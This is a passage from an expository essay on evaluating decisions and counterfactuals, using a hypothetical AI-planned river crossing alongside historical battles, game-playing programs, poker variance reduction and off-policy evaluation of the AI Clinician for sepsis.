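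The evidence for his doubts is less exact than it is for the raid, because nobody is known to have put a figure on the Surge's chances. Some of it comes from his memoir, published in 2020, when he knew how the policy had turned out. Friedman and Zeckhauser find the memoir credible on this point because it makes his decision look worse. Hindsight could still have made him remember his doubts as stronger than they were.

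They also warn that one or two cases cannot separate skill from luck. Suppose a leader correctly gives a policy a 75 per cent chance of success, while a typical adviser gives it 50. The policy will fail a quarter of the time, and the leader will then seem to have had worse foresight than the adviser. Obama's estimate for Abbottabad may likewise have been a reasonable reading of the intelligence. He may also have sounded more doubtful than he was, to protect himself in case the raid failed.

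### Forecasts for the crossing

To use this method at the river, the headquarters would have the system and the staff write down their forecasts separately before the crossing. One forecast of victory or defeat would be nearly useless. If the true chance of success were 70 per cent, and the system always said 70 while the staff said 60, it would take about 340 crossings before the system's advantage clearly stood out from chance. The headquarters would learn more from forecasts of several events along the way. Here is how one crossing might turn out, with invented figures:

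| Event | System's forecast | Staff's forecast | Did it happen? | System's Brier score | Staff's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last bridging company arrives by hour 36 | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| The enemy brings up more guns during the wait | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The first bridge lasts at least six hours | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A whole division is across by nightfall | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
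| Average | | | | 0.195 | 0.165 |

The corps crossed, and the system made the better forecast for three of the four events. But the staff have the better average score, because the system was badly wrong about the enemy's guns. That mistake matters because the danger that the enemy would use the time was one of the main arguments against waiting. A headquarters that looked only at the successful crossing would probably miss it. Four connected events are far too few to prove that the staff forecast better, but the headquarters could add more from every operation and exercise.

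The comparison is fair only if both sides had similar information. If the system processed thousands of sensor reports that no officer had time to open, a better score would not necessarily mean better judgement. This would matter to anyone assessing the staff's skill, but less to a commander who only wants to know which forecasts to believe.

A system could also forecast well but plan badly, either because it gave too little weight to losing a day or because it did not use its stated forecasts when it chose 36 hours.

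Some of the forecasts that matter most will never be scored, because they concern options that were not chosen. Suppose the system gave a crossing after only 12 hours a 45 per cent chance of success, and the staff gave it 65 per cent. This difference may be the whole reason they disagreed about the plan. But the corps waited 36 hours, so neither forecast can be checked against a result.

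## Whether anyone can say what another choice would have brought

The untested forecasts for a 12-hour wait belong to a wider problem. Clausewitz would not let a critic condemn a choice without pointing out a better one, but a sceptic could reply that nobody can ever show that the other choice was better:

1. A choice is good or bad only by comparison with its alternatives.
2. People see the result of only one alternative, the one the commander chose.
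3. The enemy would have answered a different choice differently, so nobody can find the other result by changing one order and leaving the rest of the battle as it was.
4. Therefore nobody can make the comparison.

Michael Howard remarked that "grown-up historians don't waste time on counterfactuals", meaning claims about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. MacKay, Price and Wood quote him in *Weighing the Fog of War* and reply that historians try to explain why events turned out as they did, so they have to consider how else events might have turned out. An officer who complains that the corps lost a hundred soldiers because of the 36-hour wait is already claiming that those soldiers would have survived a shorter one.

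### One crossing and two possible results

The statistician Paul Holland gave the second premise a name in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let Y(36) be the number of casualties if the corps waits 36 hours, and Y(12) the number if it waits 12. The effect of the longer wait is

Y(36) − Y(12).

If the corps waits 36 hours and suffers 280 casualties, Y(36) is 280. Nobody will observe Y(12), the casualties it would have suffered after waiting only 12 hours, because the corps cannot go back and make the same crossing a day earlier.

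Holland described two ways round the problem, both of which rely on an assumption. Someone who wants to know what a light switch does can flick it up and down, assuming that nothing else in the room has changed. A medical researcher gives a drug to some patients and not to others, then compares the averages, assuming that the two groups were alike to begin with. An army could in theory toss a coin before each crossing to decide how long to wait. But if the longer wait raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, it would need nearly 800 crossings to have a good chance of noticing. (Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision rule would have done from records of decisions made under another, is a relative of this second method.)

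The philosopher David Lewis asked what makes a counterfactual true, whether or not anyone can find out. On the account in his *Counterfactuals* (1973), "if the corps had waited 12 hours, it would have got across" is true if some possible world where it waits and gets across is more like the real world than any where it waits and fails. Lewis later explained that this likeness depends mainly on a shared past. The closest world matches ours until just before the order, when a tiny change leads the commander to decide otherwise, and then continues under much the same laws of nature. The enemy in that world responds to the delay, so the third premise makes the claim harder to check but does not stop it from being true.

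Judging a decision does not always require knowing what another choice would have brought. Suppose a commander waits to cross a river, and a freak flood sweeps the bridges away at hour 37. Crossing after 12 hours would have turned out better, but the commander had to choose between the options by their prospects, not their results. People can estimate the prospects of a course that nobody took, even if they cannot know its results. Those estimates need support and must allow for the enemy's response.

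### Six tests for a historical counterfactual

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). An officer at the river might claim that the corps would have lost fewer soldiers without the delay. The tests would apply to that claim as follows.

1. Clarity. The claim must specify what changes and what effect follows. "Without the delay" could mean crossing at once or after 12 hours, and the losses could be those at the river or those of the whole campaign.
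2. Logical consistency, which Tetlock and Belkin also call cotenability. The assumptions must be compatible with the change and with one another. If the last bridging company arrived at hour 35, the officer cannot have the corps cross at hour 12 on that company's bridge.
3. Historical consistency. The claim should alter as few known facts as possible. Crossing at hour 12 with the equipment already there requires only a different order. Crossing at hour 12 with all the bridges requires the engineers to have set out a day earlier, when the enemy might have seen them.
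4. Consistency with theory. The steps from the change to its effect should fit what people know about how such things work. Engineers know how many vehicles a ferry can carry in an hour, and the officer's imaginary crossing should not need more.
5. Consistency with statistics. If most crossings with so little equipment have ended in heavy losses, the officer must explain why this one would have been different.
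6. Projectability. The reasoning should have consequences that people can check elsewhere. If the enemy used the 36 hours to dig in, air photographs should show more new trenches at places where the corps waited than at places where it attacked at once.

A claim can pass all six tests and still be false, though failing even one is strong reason to doubt it. Another officer could argue just as carefully that a crossing at hour 12 would have led to more deaths. The sixth test is the most useful for settling such a dispute, because both officers have to look for new evidence to apply it.

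### Drawing the Battle of Britain from a lottery machine

Some researchers have quantified military counterfactuals. In *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020) asked whether the Luftwaffe could have won control of the air over southern England in 1940. Many historians think it made a crucial mistake on 7 September, when it shifted its focus from airfields to bombing London.

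The University of York compares their method, called bootstrapping, to writing the events of each day of the battle on a ball and putting the balls in a lottery machine. The researchers draw a ball, record what is on it, put it back and draw again until they have an imaginary campaign, in which some real days appear several times and others not at all. They repeat this 10,000 times. To simulate a different German choice, they make some days more likely to come up, such as those when the Luftwaffe attacked airfields.

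To define victory, Fagan and colleagues estimated Britain's strength in fighter pilots day by day, and counted the Germans as winning if it stayed below a threshold for about ten days before tides that suited an invasion. Nobody knows the right threshold, so they worked backwards from the views of three imaginary historians, who give Britain a 50, 84 and 97.7 per cent chance of winning the real battle. The first and third historians' thresholds differ by only 109 pilots out of about 1,400. The table shows what each historian should believe about Britain's chances if the Germans had acted differently.

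| German choice | Historian who thought it a coin toss | Historian who gave Britain 84% | Historian who gave Britain 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Both of these | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| More attacks on airfields and none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| The same targets and an earlier start | almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

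The three historians still disagree about each scenario, but they should all think the switch to London helped the British. An advantage of the method is that people who cannot agree how close a battle was may still agree which choice was better.

The main assumption is that the days were statistically alike and did not affect one another. For the first scenario, the researchers extended the phase of 24 August to 6 September by a month, so they built 44 days of fighting from the records of 14. By the fourth week of heavy attacks on its airfields, the Royal Air Force might have moved its squadrons north of the Thames, or its pilots might have been too tired to fight as well as before. Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how the British would have responded if the Germans had done better, which is the sceptic's third premise.

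The method also produces an estimate when the question is badly posed, with no sign that anything is wrong. To demonstrate this, Fagan and colleagues simulated the battle with more typical weather, and the first historian's estimate of Britain's chances rose from 50 to 58 per cent. But the weather had differed between the phases of the battle, so changing the proportion of clear days also changed how often the simulation drew each phase. They think this probably explains almost all of the increase.

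The earlier start has a much larger effect than staying away from London, but the Germans were less able to choose it. The French were still fighting through most of June, and the Luftwaffe had lost 1,428 aircraft in the campaign in the west. Heavier attacks on airfields would have required much better intelligence about which ones mattered. Fagan and colleagues recognise these as cotenability problems, which Tetlock and Belkin's second test is meant to detect.

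Even if the bombing of London was a damaging mistake, it may not have been a bad decision on the information the Germans had. According to one account that Fagan and colleagues cite, the Luftwaffe believed that the British fighters had already withdrawn north of the Thames. A reconstruction uses the true number of British pilots, which the German commanders did not know, so it can estimate how good a choice really was. Judging the decision would require running the reconstruction again with what the Germans believed.

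### A lucky escape at Dogger Bank

On 24 January 1915, five British battlecruisers, fast warships with heavy guns and thin armour, chased a smaller German force across the North Sea. The British sank one ship, the *Blücher*, but a muddled signal from their damaged flagship, the *Lion*, let the others escape. The British commander, Admiral Beatty, blamed the signal less than the subordinates who obeyed it instead of pursuing the enemy. The British believed they had missed a decisive victory, and many later historians agreed.

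MacKay and colleagues tested this with a simulation in which gun turrets fire one shell at a time. Each shell has some chance of hitting, each hit has some chance of knocking out a turret, and a few hits destroy the whole ship. Each side does damage in proportion to the number of its guns still firing, a principle named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester. Small advantages therefore grow quickly. If five ships fight four identical ones to the end, the five win with about three left, because 5² − 4² = 3².

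The researchers did not know the exact chances of a hit or an explosion, so they started with estimates averaged from Dogger Bank and the much larger Battle of Jutland in 1916. They simulated the battle millions of times, kept the runs that came close to the real result, and used them to improve the estimates. This is a form of Bayesian reasoning, like the staff's calculation about sound and unsound plans, except that the odds come from a simulation.

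The simulation reproduced the number of hits on each side well. But in a typical run the British had lost a ship by the time the *Lion* and *Blücher* dropped out of their lines, while in the real battle they had lost none. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the British were very lucky, and that the muddled signal almost certainly saved them from losses. If so, Beatty learned the wrong lesson. His report recommended changes, but not to how his ships handled ammunition, and three British battlecruisers later blew up at Jutland.

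The result depends heavily on whether Jutland is a fair guide to a battle fought 16 months earlier. If British crews had become more careless with explosives in the meantime, or if the explosions at Jutland were bad luck, the simulation would overestimate the danger at Dogger Bank. MacKay and colleagues found no clear evidence that the crews had changed their habits. They matched the simulation to the record only until about 10.30, but their claim about the signal concerns 11.02, when the lines were no longer the same.

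In a shorter article with the same title, MacKay and colleagues say that the method works only in uncommon circumstances, when the situation is simple, the model well founded and the estimates precise. At Dogger Bank, two lines of ships exchanged fire on open water while the smaller vessels stayed out of the way. MacKay, Price and Wood later re-analysed Jutland in *Weight of Shell Must Tell*. Jutland was a harder case because smaller ships played a larger part and the big ships fought several separate exchanges. A corps crossing a river, with infantry, engineers and villages on the far bank, would be harder still to model.

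### What won the 1991 Gulf War

A researcher was able to vary several causes in turn for another battle. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate of loss in its quick victory of 1967. Many people credited advanced weapons, while others blamed Iraqi incompetence. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that neither explanation was enough on its own.

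His main evidence was the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire and another, it seems, to their own side. Researchers later reconstructed each vehicle's movements minute by minute and put them into a computer simulation, which let them rerun the battle with one thing changed.

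The Iraqis had made two mistakes that mattered. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which made the tanks easy to see and did not stop a shell. Their forward posts also failed to warn them that the Americans were coming. The Americans had thermal sights that let them see through the sandstorm. American aircraft also controlled the sky, so many Iraqi crews had left their tanks to shelter from air attack.

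| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in, but still no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned, but tanks still behind sand | about 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in and crews warned | almost 50 |
| Americans without thermal sights, both Iraqi mistakes kept | 16 |
| Americans without thermal sights or control of the air, both mistakes kept | 40 |
| American attack strung out, nothing else changed | more than 25 |

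Correcting only the Iraqis' missing warning, or only the way their tanks were dug in, made very little difference, but when both were corrected the Americans lost about 48 more vehicles. Nobody can therefore say how much the missing warning contributed to the victory without also saying how the tanks were dug in. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons let skilled troops punish mistakes far more severely than before. Similarly, a single feature of a plan, such as a 36-hour wait, may look useless when an analyst changes it alone, even if it matters a great deal in combination with something else.

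Four analysts disputed Biddle's explanation, and his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) summarises and answers their arguments. Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts to how well each side understood what was happening around it. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough to win. At Burqan, American marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Press argued that at Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi shells could not pierce the newest American tanks even at close range.

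Biddle answered that Press had explained why the coalition won easily, but not why its losses were so much lower than in earlier easy victories. The marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is usually safer than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits, though they still destroyed four American tanks. A battle against such poor gunners could not show how the American tanks would have fared against skilled opponents. Biddle's replies are persuasive on both battles, though they depend partly on his choice of the more demanding question.

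In his reply to Press, Biddle also explained that the simulation program gives all troops American standards of skill unless the user adds mistakes, which changes how the table should be read. The run in which almost 50 vehicles were lost matched the Americans against equally skilled soldiers with Iraqi equipment, not against the real Iraqi army with better trenches and sentries. This is a reasonable way to test a theory about skill and technology, but it fails Tetlock and Belkin's third test as a claim about what the Iraqis could have done that afternoon.

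The simulation also left the American attack unchanged. A real commander who lost ten vehicles in the first few minutes might have pulled back and called for artillery. Nobody knows whether this would have saved the others. The sceptic's third premise therefore has some force, even for a battle that was largely over within an hour.

### Why questions about the longer term are harder

Counterfactual questions differ greatly in how well anyone can answer them.

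| Kind of question | At the river | In history | What an analyst can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short engagement between known forces | Would the first boats have got across at hour 12? | How many ships should the British have lost at Dogger Bank? | A range of results with rough odds, if the model fits similar fights |
| A campaign | Would the corps have held the far bank for two weeks? | Would the Luftwaffe have won control of the air if it had kept attacking airfields? | A comparison of options that holds only if the enemy does not adapt much |
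| A war with political responses | Would the enemy government have asked for peace? | Would Britain have made peace if the Luftwaffe had won? | Arguments for and against, and seldom a defensible number |

Fagan and colleagues addressed only the second kind of question. They estimated how often the Luftwaffe would have created the conditions for an invasion, but not whether the invasion would have succeeded. They also thought no one could objectively quantify how far success in the air would have changed the political situation.

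The enemy commander's response matters more as time passes because he has more ways to respond. In the first hour of the crossing, he can use only the guns and troops already within reach. If his reserve is 60 kilometres away and moves at 15 kilometres an hour, it cannot affect the fighting for four hours. By the next day he may have brought up the reserve, shelled the bridges or retreated to better ground. A month later his allies may have sent help, and his government may have dismissed him.

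Errors also accumulate. Suppose that an analyst can predict each important enemy decision with 90 per cent accuracy, and that each prediction depends on the last one being right. The chance of getting the whole sequence right falls to 59 per cent after five decisions and 12 per cent after 20. Clausewitz's claim that pursuing Blücher in 1814 would have driven the allies back behind the Rhine depends on several commanders and governments reacting as he expected.

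But some long-term questions are easy to answer. If the corps outnumbers the enemy ten to one and has ample supplies, it will probably get across within a week whether it waits 12 hours or 36. The analyst does not have to predict every enemy decision, because none of them is likely to change the result. The sceptic's third premise is usually true, but the conclusion follows only if the enemy's possible responses would change which option was better.

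### When nobody knows what the plan was meant to achieve

Historians know a good deal about why the Luftwaffe bombed London. Its commanders hoped the British would send up fighters to defend the city, so that German fighters could destroy them. Attacking airfields was the obvious alternative and British fighter losses were the obvious effect to measure, so Fagan and colleagues could build their comparison around them.

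The analysts at the river have no such guide. The system may have chosen 36 hours over 12 because of the bridges, or over 60 because of the enemy's reinforcements. It may have rejected a crossing further upstream that nobody in the headquarters had considered. Suppose the analysts compare 36 hours with 12 and estimate that the longer wait would cause 40 more casualties on average. They might call the plan a mistake without looking 50 kilometres away, where the neighbouring corps was attacking. The wait might have saved many more lives there by keeping an enemy division at the river.

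They could look at everything instead, but they would then probably find a benefit by accident. Four alternatives and five possible effects make 20 comparisons. Suppose the plan is no better than the others and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of favouring it by luck. If the comparisons were independent, which they would not quite be, the chance that at least one favours the plan would be 64 per cent. An officer who wants to defend the system could then present the accidental benefit as the plan's hidden purpose.

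The headquarters can avoid part of this difficulty by judging the plan against the army's aims instead of the system's unknown ones. Before the crossing, the staff could write down which alternatives to compare, which effects matter to the commander and when to measure them. If the system saved a list of the options it considered, they could add the plan's strongest rivals from that list. They could then judge whether the wait served the commander's purposes.

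The staff would still find it hard to decide when to stop measuring. If they knew that the wait was meant to save the bridges, they could look for the effect on the day of the crossing. Without a stated reason, they would not know when to look. The benefit might come on the third day, when a rested reserve holds off a counterattack, or in the third week, after the enemy has made dozens of its own decisions. If the corps has gained nothing after a week, the system's defenders can say that the staff stopped looking too soon.

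## Re-running the machine to compare its choices

Clausewitz never found out whether Bonaparte had considered staying behind fortified lines at Mantua. Even if Clausewitz could have asked him, Bonaparte would have answered knowing how the siege had ended. An inquiry into the river crossing could avoid this problem by putting the same question to the same AI strategist again, if the headquarters keeps the exact version of the system, everything the staff fed into it and the settings they used. The stored system has no information about the battle because its files date from before the crossing.

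The inquiry can also repeat the staff's test of adding or removing a report. Suppose a forecaster had warned of a flood, but an officer left the warning out of the request. The inquiry could run the system 100 times with the warning and 100 times without it. If the system chose 36 hours in 90 runs without the warning and in 15 with it, the omission probably changed the plan.

To re-run the system, the army needs its own copy of the model, because the supplier may withdraw it after a year or two. A newer version's training data may include news reports of the battle, which would give it hindsight. If the system looked up the weather in a database, the headquarters must also save the database as it stood that day. The inquiry will still need many runs, as the staff did for their consistency checks, because the model may not repeat itself exactly even with the randomness in its choice of words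 turned off. A busy computer may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the answer.

Re-running the system shows only what it would have chosen. If it recommends crossing after 12 hours once it has the flood warning, the inquiry still does not know whether the corps would have got across then, because the enemy would have responded differently. The system may predict a 60 per cent chance of success, but that forecast comes from the machine under investigation. Running it 1,000 times would measure the forecast's consistency, not its accuracy. To compare the two choices, the inquiry needs another way to value them. Researchers have developed several for games and, less securely, for medicine.

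### Scoring a move without the result

A strong chess or Go program can estimate a player's chance of winning from any position. To score a move, an analyst compares the program's estimate after that move with its estimate after the best move it can find. If the best move would have left Black with a 55 per cent chance of winning, and the move Black played leaves 48 per cent, Black's move was seven percentage points worse. That score stays the same even if Black goes on to win because the opponent blunders. The score also uses only information the player could see, because the whole position is on the board.

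In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues applied this method to more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have played in the same position, which required generating 58 billion alternative continuations. Human moves improved noticeably after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

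Related work suggests that the programs caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to one, did not improve significantly.

Players who study with a program learn to play its moves, so they will score better when a similar program marks them, even if those moves are no better than the old ones. The comparison with the soldiers does not rule this out, since they had no program to copy. The best reason to trust these scores is that the programs beat human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while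 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Even an accurate score can mislead if it depends on the player continuing as well as the program would. A move that wins only if the next 20 moves are perfect may be a poor choice for a tired human. Scoring military plans on the assumption of flawless execution would likewise favour plans that no real corps could carry out.

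### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker is a closer comparison with war, because players hide their cards and luck can decide a hand. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes), which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Their method, the "action-informed value assessment tool", gets more information from each hand by correcting its result for luck.

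Suppose a card player is waiting for the last card, which has a one in four chance of helping her. Before the match, the analysts chose a program that roughly estimates how much she will win or lose. It estimates that she will win $80 if the good card comes and lose $20 if it doesn't. The analysts then take three steps.

1. They average the two estimates using the known odds: 0.25 × $80 + 0.75 × (−$20) = $5.
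2. From this average, they subtract the estimate for the card that came. The correction is $5 − $80 = −$75 after the good card, and $5 + $20 = +$25 after a bad one.
3. They add the correction to what she really won or lost.

Suppose that she really wins $90 with the good card and loses $10 with a bad one.

| | Good card (1 in 4) | Bad card (3 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | +$90 | −$10 | +$15 |
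| Correction for luck | −$75 | +$25 | $0 |
| Corrected result | +$15 | +$15 | +$15 |

The corrected result is $15 whichever card comes, so one hand is enough to show what the situation was worth. This works even though both estimates were $10 too low. If the program had got the estimates backwards, with −$20 for the good card and +$80 for a bad one, the corrected results would have been +$165 and −$35. These still average $15, but they are twice as far apart as the real results. Bad estimates therefore make the method less useful without biasing it, that is, without shifting the average.

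The same reasoning covers a hand with many chance events. Let R be the real result, u(o) the estimate after the outcome o that occurred, and E[u] the average of the estimates over all the outcomes that could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities. Then

corrected result = R + the sum of (E[u] − u(o)) over all the chance events.

Over many hands, u(o) averages E[u], so each term in the sum averages zero. Adding these terms therefore leaves the average of R unchanged, so players cannot make themselves look better by adapting their play to the method.

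Earlier methods corrected only for the cards. Burch and colleagues also correct for the random choices of any player whose strategy the analysts know. A good poker program varies its play so that opponents cannot predict it. If it bets 70 per cent of the time in some position and checks otherwise, its choice in any one hand is a matter of luck, and the analysts can correct for it. They also average over the private cards the program might have held. The opponent could not see these cards, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. The analysts therefore only have to weight each possibility by how likely the program was to play as it did with those cards.

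Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation of the results fell by a little over 68 per cent, from about 26 chips a hand to about 8. Correcting only for the cards reduced it by 18 per cent. Since the number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, analysts could reach the same certainty with about a tenth of the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method did even better with DeepStack, another poker program.

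Correcting for luck can reverse a verdict. The program Pluribus lost money overall against human professionals, but the corrected results showed that it was the better player, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. (Sandholm helped to build Pluribus.) They also used 10,000 hands from that match to show how an analyst could cheat. By choosing the estimates after seeing the hands, they made all 14 players appear to have won more than two big blinds a hand. Poker players consider even a twentieth of that an immense win rate, and the players could not all have won, because they were playing for one another's chips. With other estimates, Kim and Sandholm could make each player appear to be a winner or a loser. The guarantee against bias holds only if analysts fix their estimates before they see the results.

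An army could correct for some of its luck in this way. Suppose the river has unpredictable fog on 30 per cent of mornings. Before the crossing, the staff estimate a 40 per cent chance of success in fog and 70 per cent in clear weather, which averages 61 per cent. They would then add 21 percentage points to the result of a crossing in fog and subtract nine from the result of one in clear weather. But fog is a small part of the luck in a battle, and nobody has a table of odds for the enemy commander's decisions.

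The comparison with games is weak in other ways too.

| What the method needs | Scoring moves in Go | Correcting for luck in poker | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The legal moves never change | The deck fixes the odds of every card | The enemy may do something nobody thought of |
| A known payoff | A win or a loss | Chips | Casualties, time and ground, with no agreed exchange rate |
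| An evaluator | It must be much better than the players | It may be poor, but analysts must choose it in advance | None has a record from thousands of real crossings |

### Reusing the records of human commanders

Off-policy evaluation does not need a simulator or an expert judge. A "policy" here is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The analyst collects records of what human commanders did and how it turned out, then gives more weight to the records in which they acted as the AI would have. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

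V = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N).

Each weight comes from multiplying together one fraction for every decision in that record:

wₙ = the product, over t = 1 to T, of πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

The symbols mean the following.

- V is the estimated average result if the AI had made the decisions.
- N is the number of past operations in the records, and n is the number of a particular one.
- Rₙ is the result of operation n, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
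- wₙ is the weight given to that operation.
- T is the number of decisions in the operation, and t counts them from first to last.
- sₜ is the situation at decision t, as the record describes it, and aₜ is what the commander did.
- πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the AI would have done the same in that situation.
- π_b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the human commanders in the records would have done it.

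Suppose an archive holds 100 river crossings, each with one decision. The commander waited in 25 of them, and 15 succeeded. He crossed at once in the other 75, and 30 succeeded. An AI that always waits would have matched the first group, so each crossing in that group gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and each crossing in the second gets a weight of 0. The estimate is (4 × 15) ÷ 100, or 60 per cent, which is the success rate when the commander waited. For an AI that waits half the time, the weights are 2 and ⅔, and the estimate is (2 × 15 + ⅔ × 30) ÷ 100, or 50 per cent.

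The staff can give the stored machine each old situation many times and count its choices to get πₑ, which they could never do with a human commander such as Napoleon.

The method is difficult to use because it requires overlap, meaning that the recorded commanders sometimes chose what the AI would choose. Suppose an operation consists of ten independent decisions, and past commanders had a 0.2 probability of making the AI's choice at each one. The probability that a record matches the AI on all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

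An archive of 10,000 operations would have about one chance in 1,000 of containing such a record. Without one, the estimated success rate is zero. If the archive does contain one, and that operation succeeded, the record's weight is 5 to the power of 10, or about 9.8 million, and the estimated success rate is nearly 98,000 per cent. The formula is unbiased because a few huge estimates would balance many zeros across a large number of archives, but this doesn't help an army that has only one.

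If past commanders never chose as the AI would, the method has no records to reweight and gives no estimate, however large the archive is. A superhuman system's best plans might well include choices that no past commander made. A human would hardly ever play AlphaGo's move 37, so records of human games could provide very little evidence about it. Lack of overlap is much less of a problem for a single choice. If past commanders made the same choice as the AI with a probability of 0.2, about 2,000 of the 10,000 records would match. The method might therefore help to decide whether corps should generally wait before crossing, but not to evaluate a whole campaign.

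The records must also include whatever led commanders to choose as they did. If commanders tended to wait when the enemy was strong and nobody recorded the enemy's strength, waiting will look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding, and adding more records with the same omission would not remove it.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers have tried all this on sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. The medical records are far better than those armies keep. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree on the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system on intensive-care records to recommend doses of both every four hours.

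They tested it on the records of about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher values meant better survival, they estimated the median value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and of the AI Clinician's at 84.5. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. Wighton reported in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial College London announcement, that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time.

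The 2018 estimates came from a variant of the formula that divides by the total of the weights instead of by N. This keeps estimates within a believable range but adds some bias. In the archive of 10,000 operations, one successful match would now give a success rate of 100 per cent instead of 98,000 per cent, but the estimate would still be based on one battle.

Gottesman and colleagues had described the danger five months earlier, using another system for sepsis. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal. Of 3,855 patients in their test data, only 25 on average had received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients' records covered fewer than four decisions on average, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

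One version of the formula ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only records that matched this policy belonged to patients who had needed neither, and most of them were less ill to begin with. The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the system's advice is also weaker evidence for the system than it sounds. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for policies of random doses and of no treatment, and both produced a similar pattern. Sicker patients got larger doses and died more often, so almost any policy that usually recommended small doses would have looked good.

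The learned advice was also unstable. A simplified version recommended the same treatment as before just 26 per cent of the time when only its random starting point was changed. An army whose system behaved like this would have to ask which of the system's many possible versions it was evaluating.

Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the 2018 paper, pointing out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this score came only from the healthiest patients and was not comparable with the others. They argued that their system could not be benefiting from the same flaw, because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They added that it did not recommend treatments doctors hardly ever used.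 In 513 of the 750 groups into which it sorted patients, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended doses.

This rules out the idea that the AI Clinician was in effect a no-treatment policy. It is much weaker evidence that enough patients had received the treatment the system advised. If doctors agreed with the system 5 per cent of the time at each decision, they would agree four times in a row for about one patient in 160,000. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also acknowledged in the 2018 paper that the system had some laboratory results before the doctors would have seen them, which makes the comparison unfair to the doctors.

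Later work found similar problems. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who received it were more likely to die anyway, and they developed a way to reduce this bias. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which used a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, argues that the measure of success can also be biased, since a patient's outcome partly reflects how ill he was before treatment. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which concerns a sedative, the effective sample was 3 of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 of 274 in a second. The paper calls these samples too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

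Imperial College has since tested the AI Clinician on current patients. In the first stage, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty doctors reviewed its advice on batches of anonymised data. In the second, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. According to Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a study of this kind aims to confirm that the software is robust and reliable, which would not show that it saves lives. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, separately examined how it handled four dangerous situations they defined in advance.

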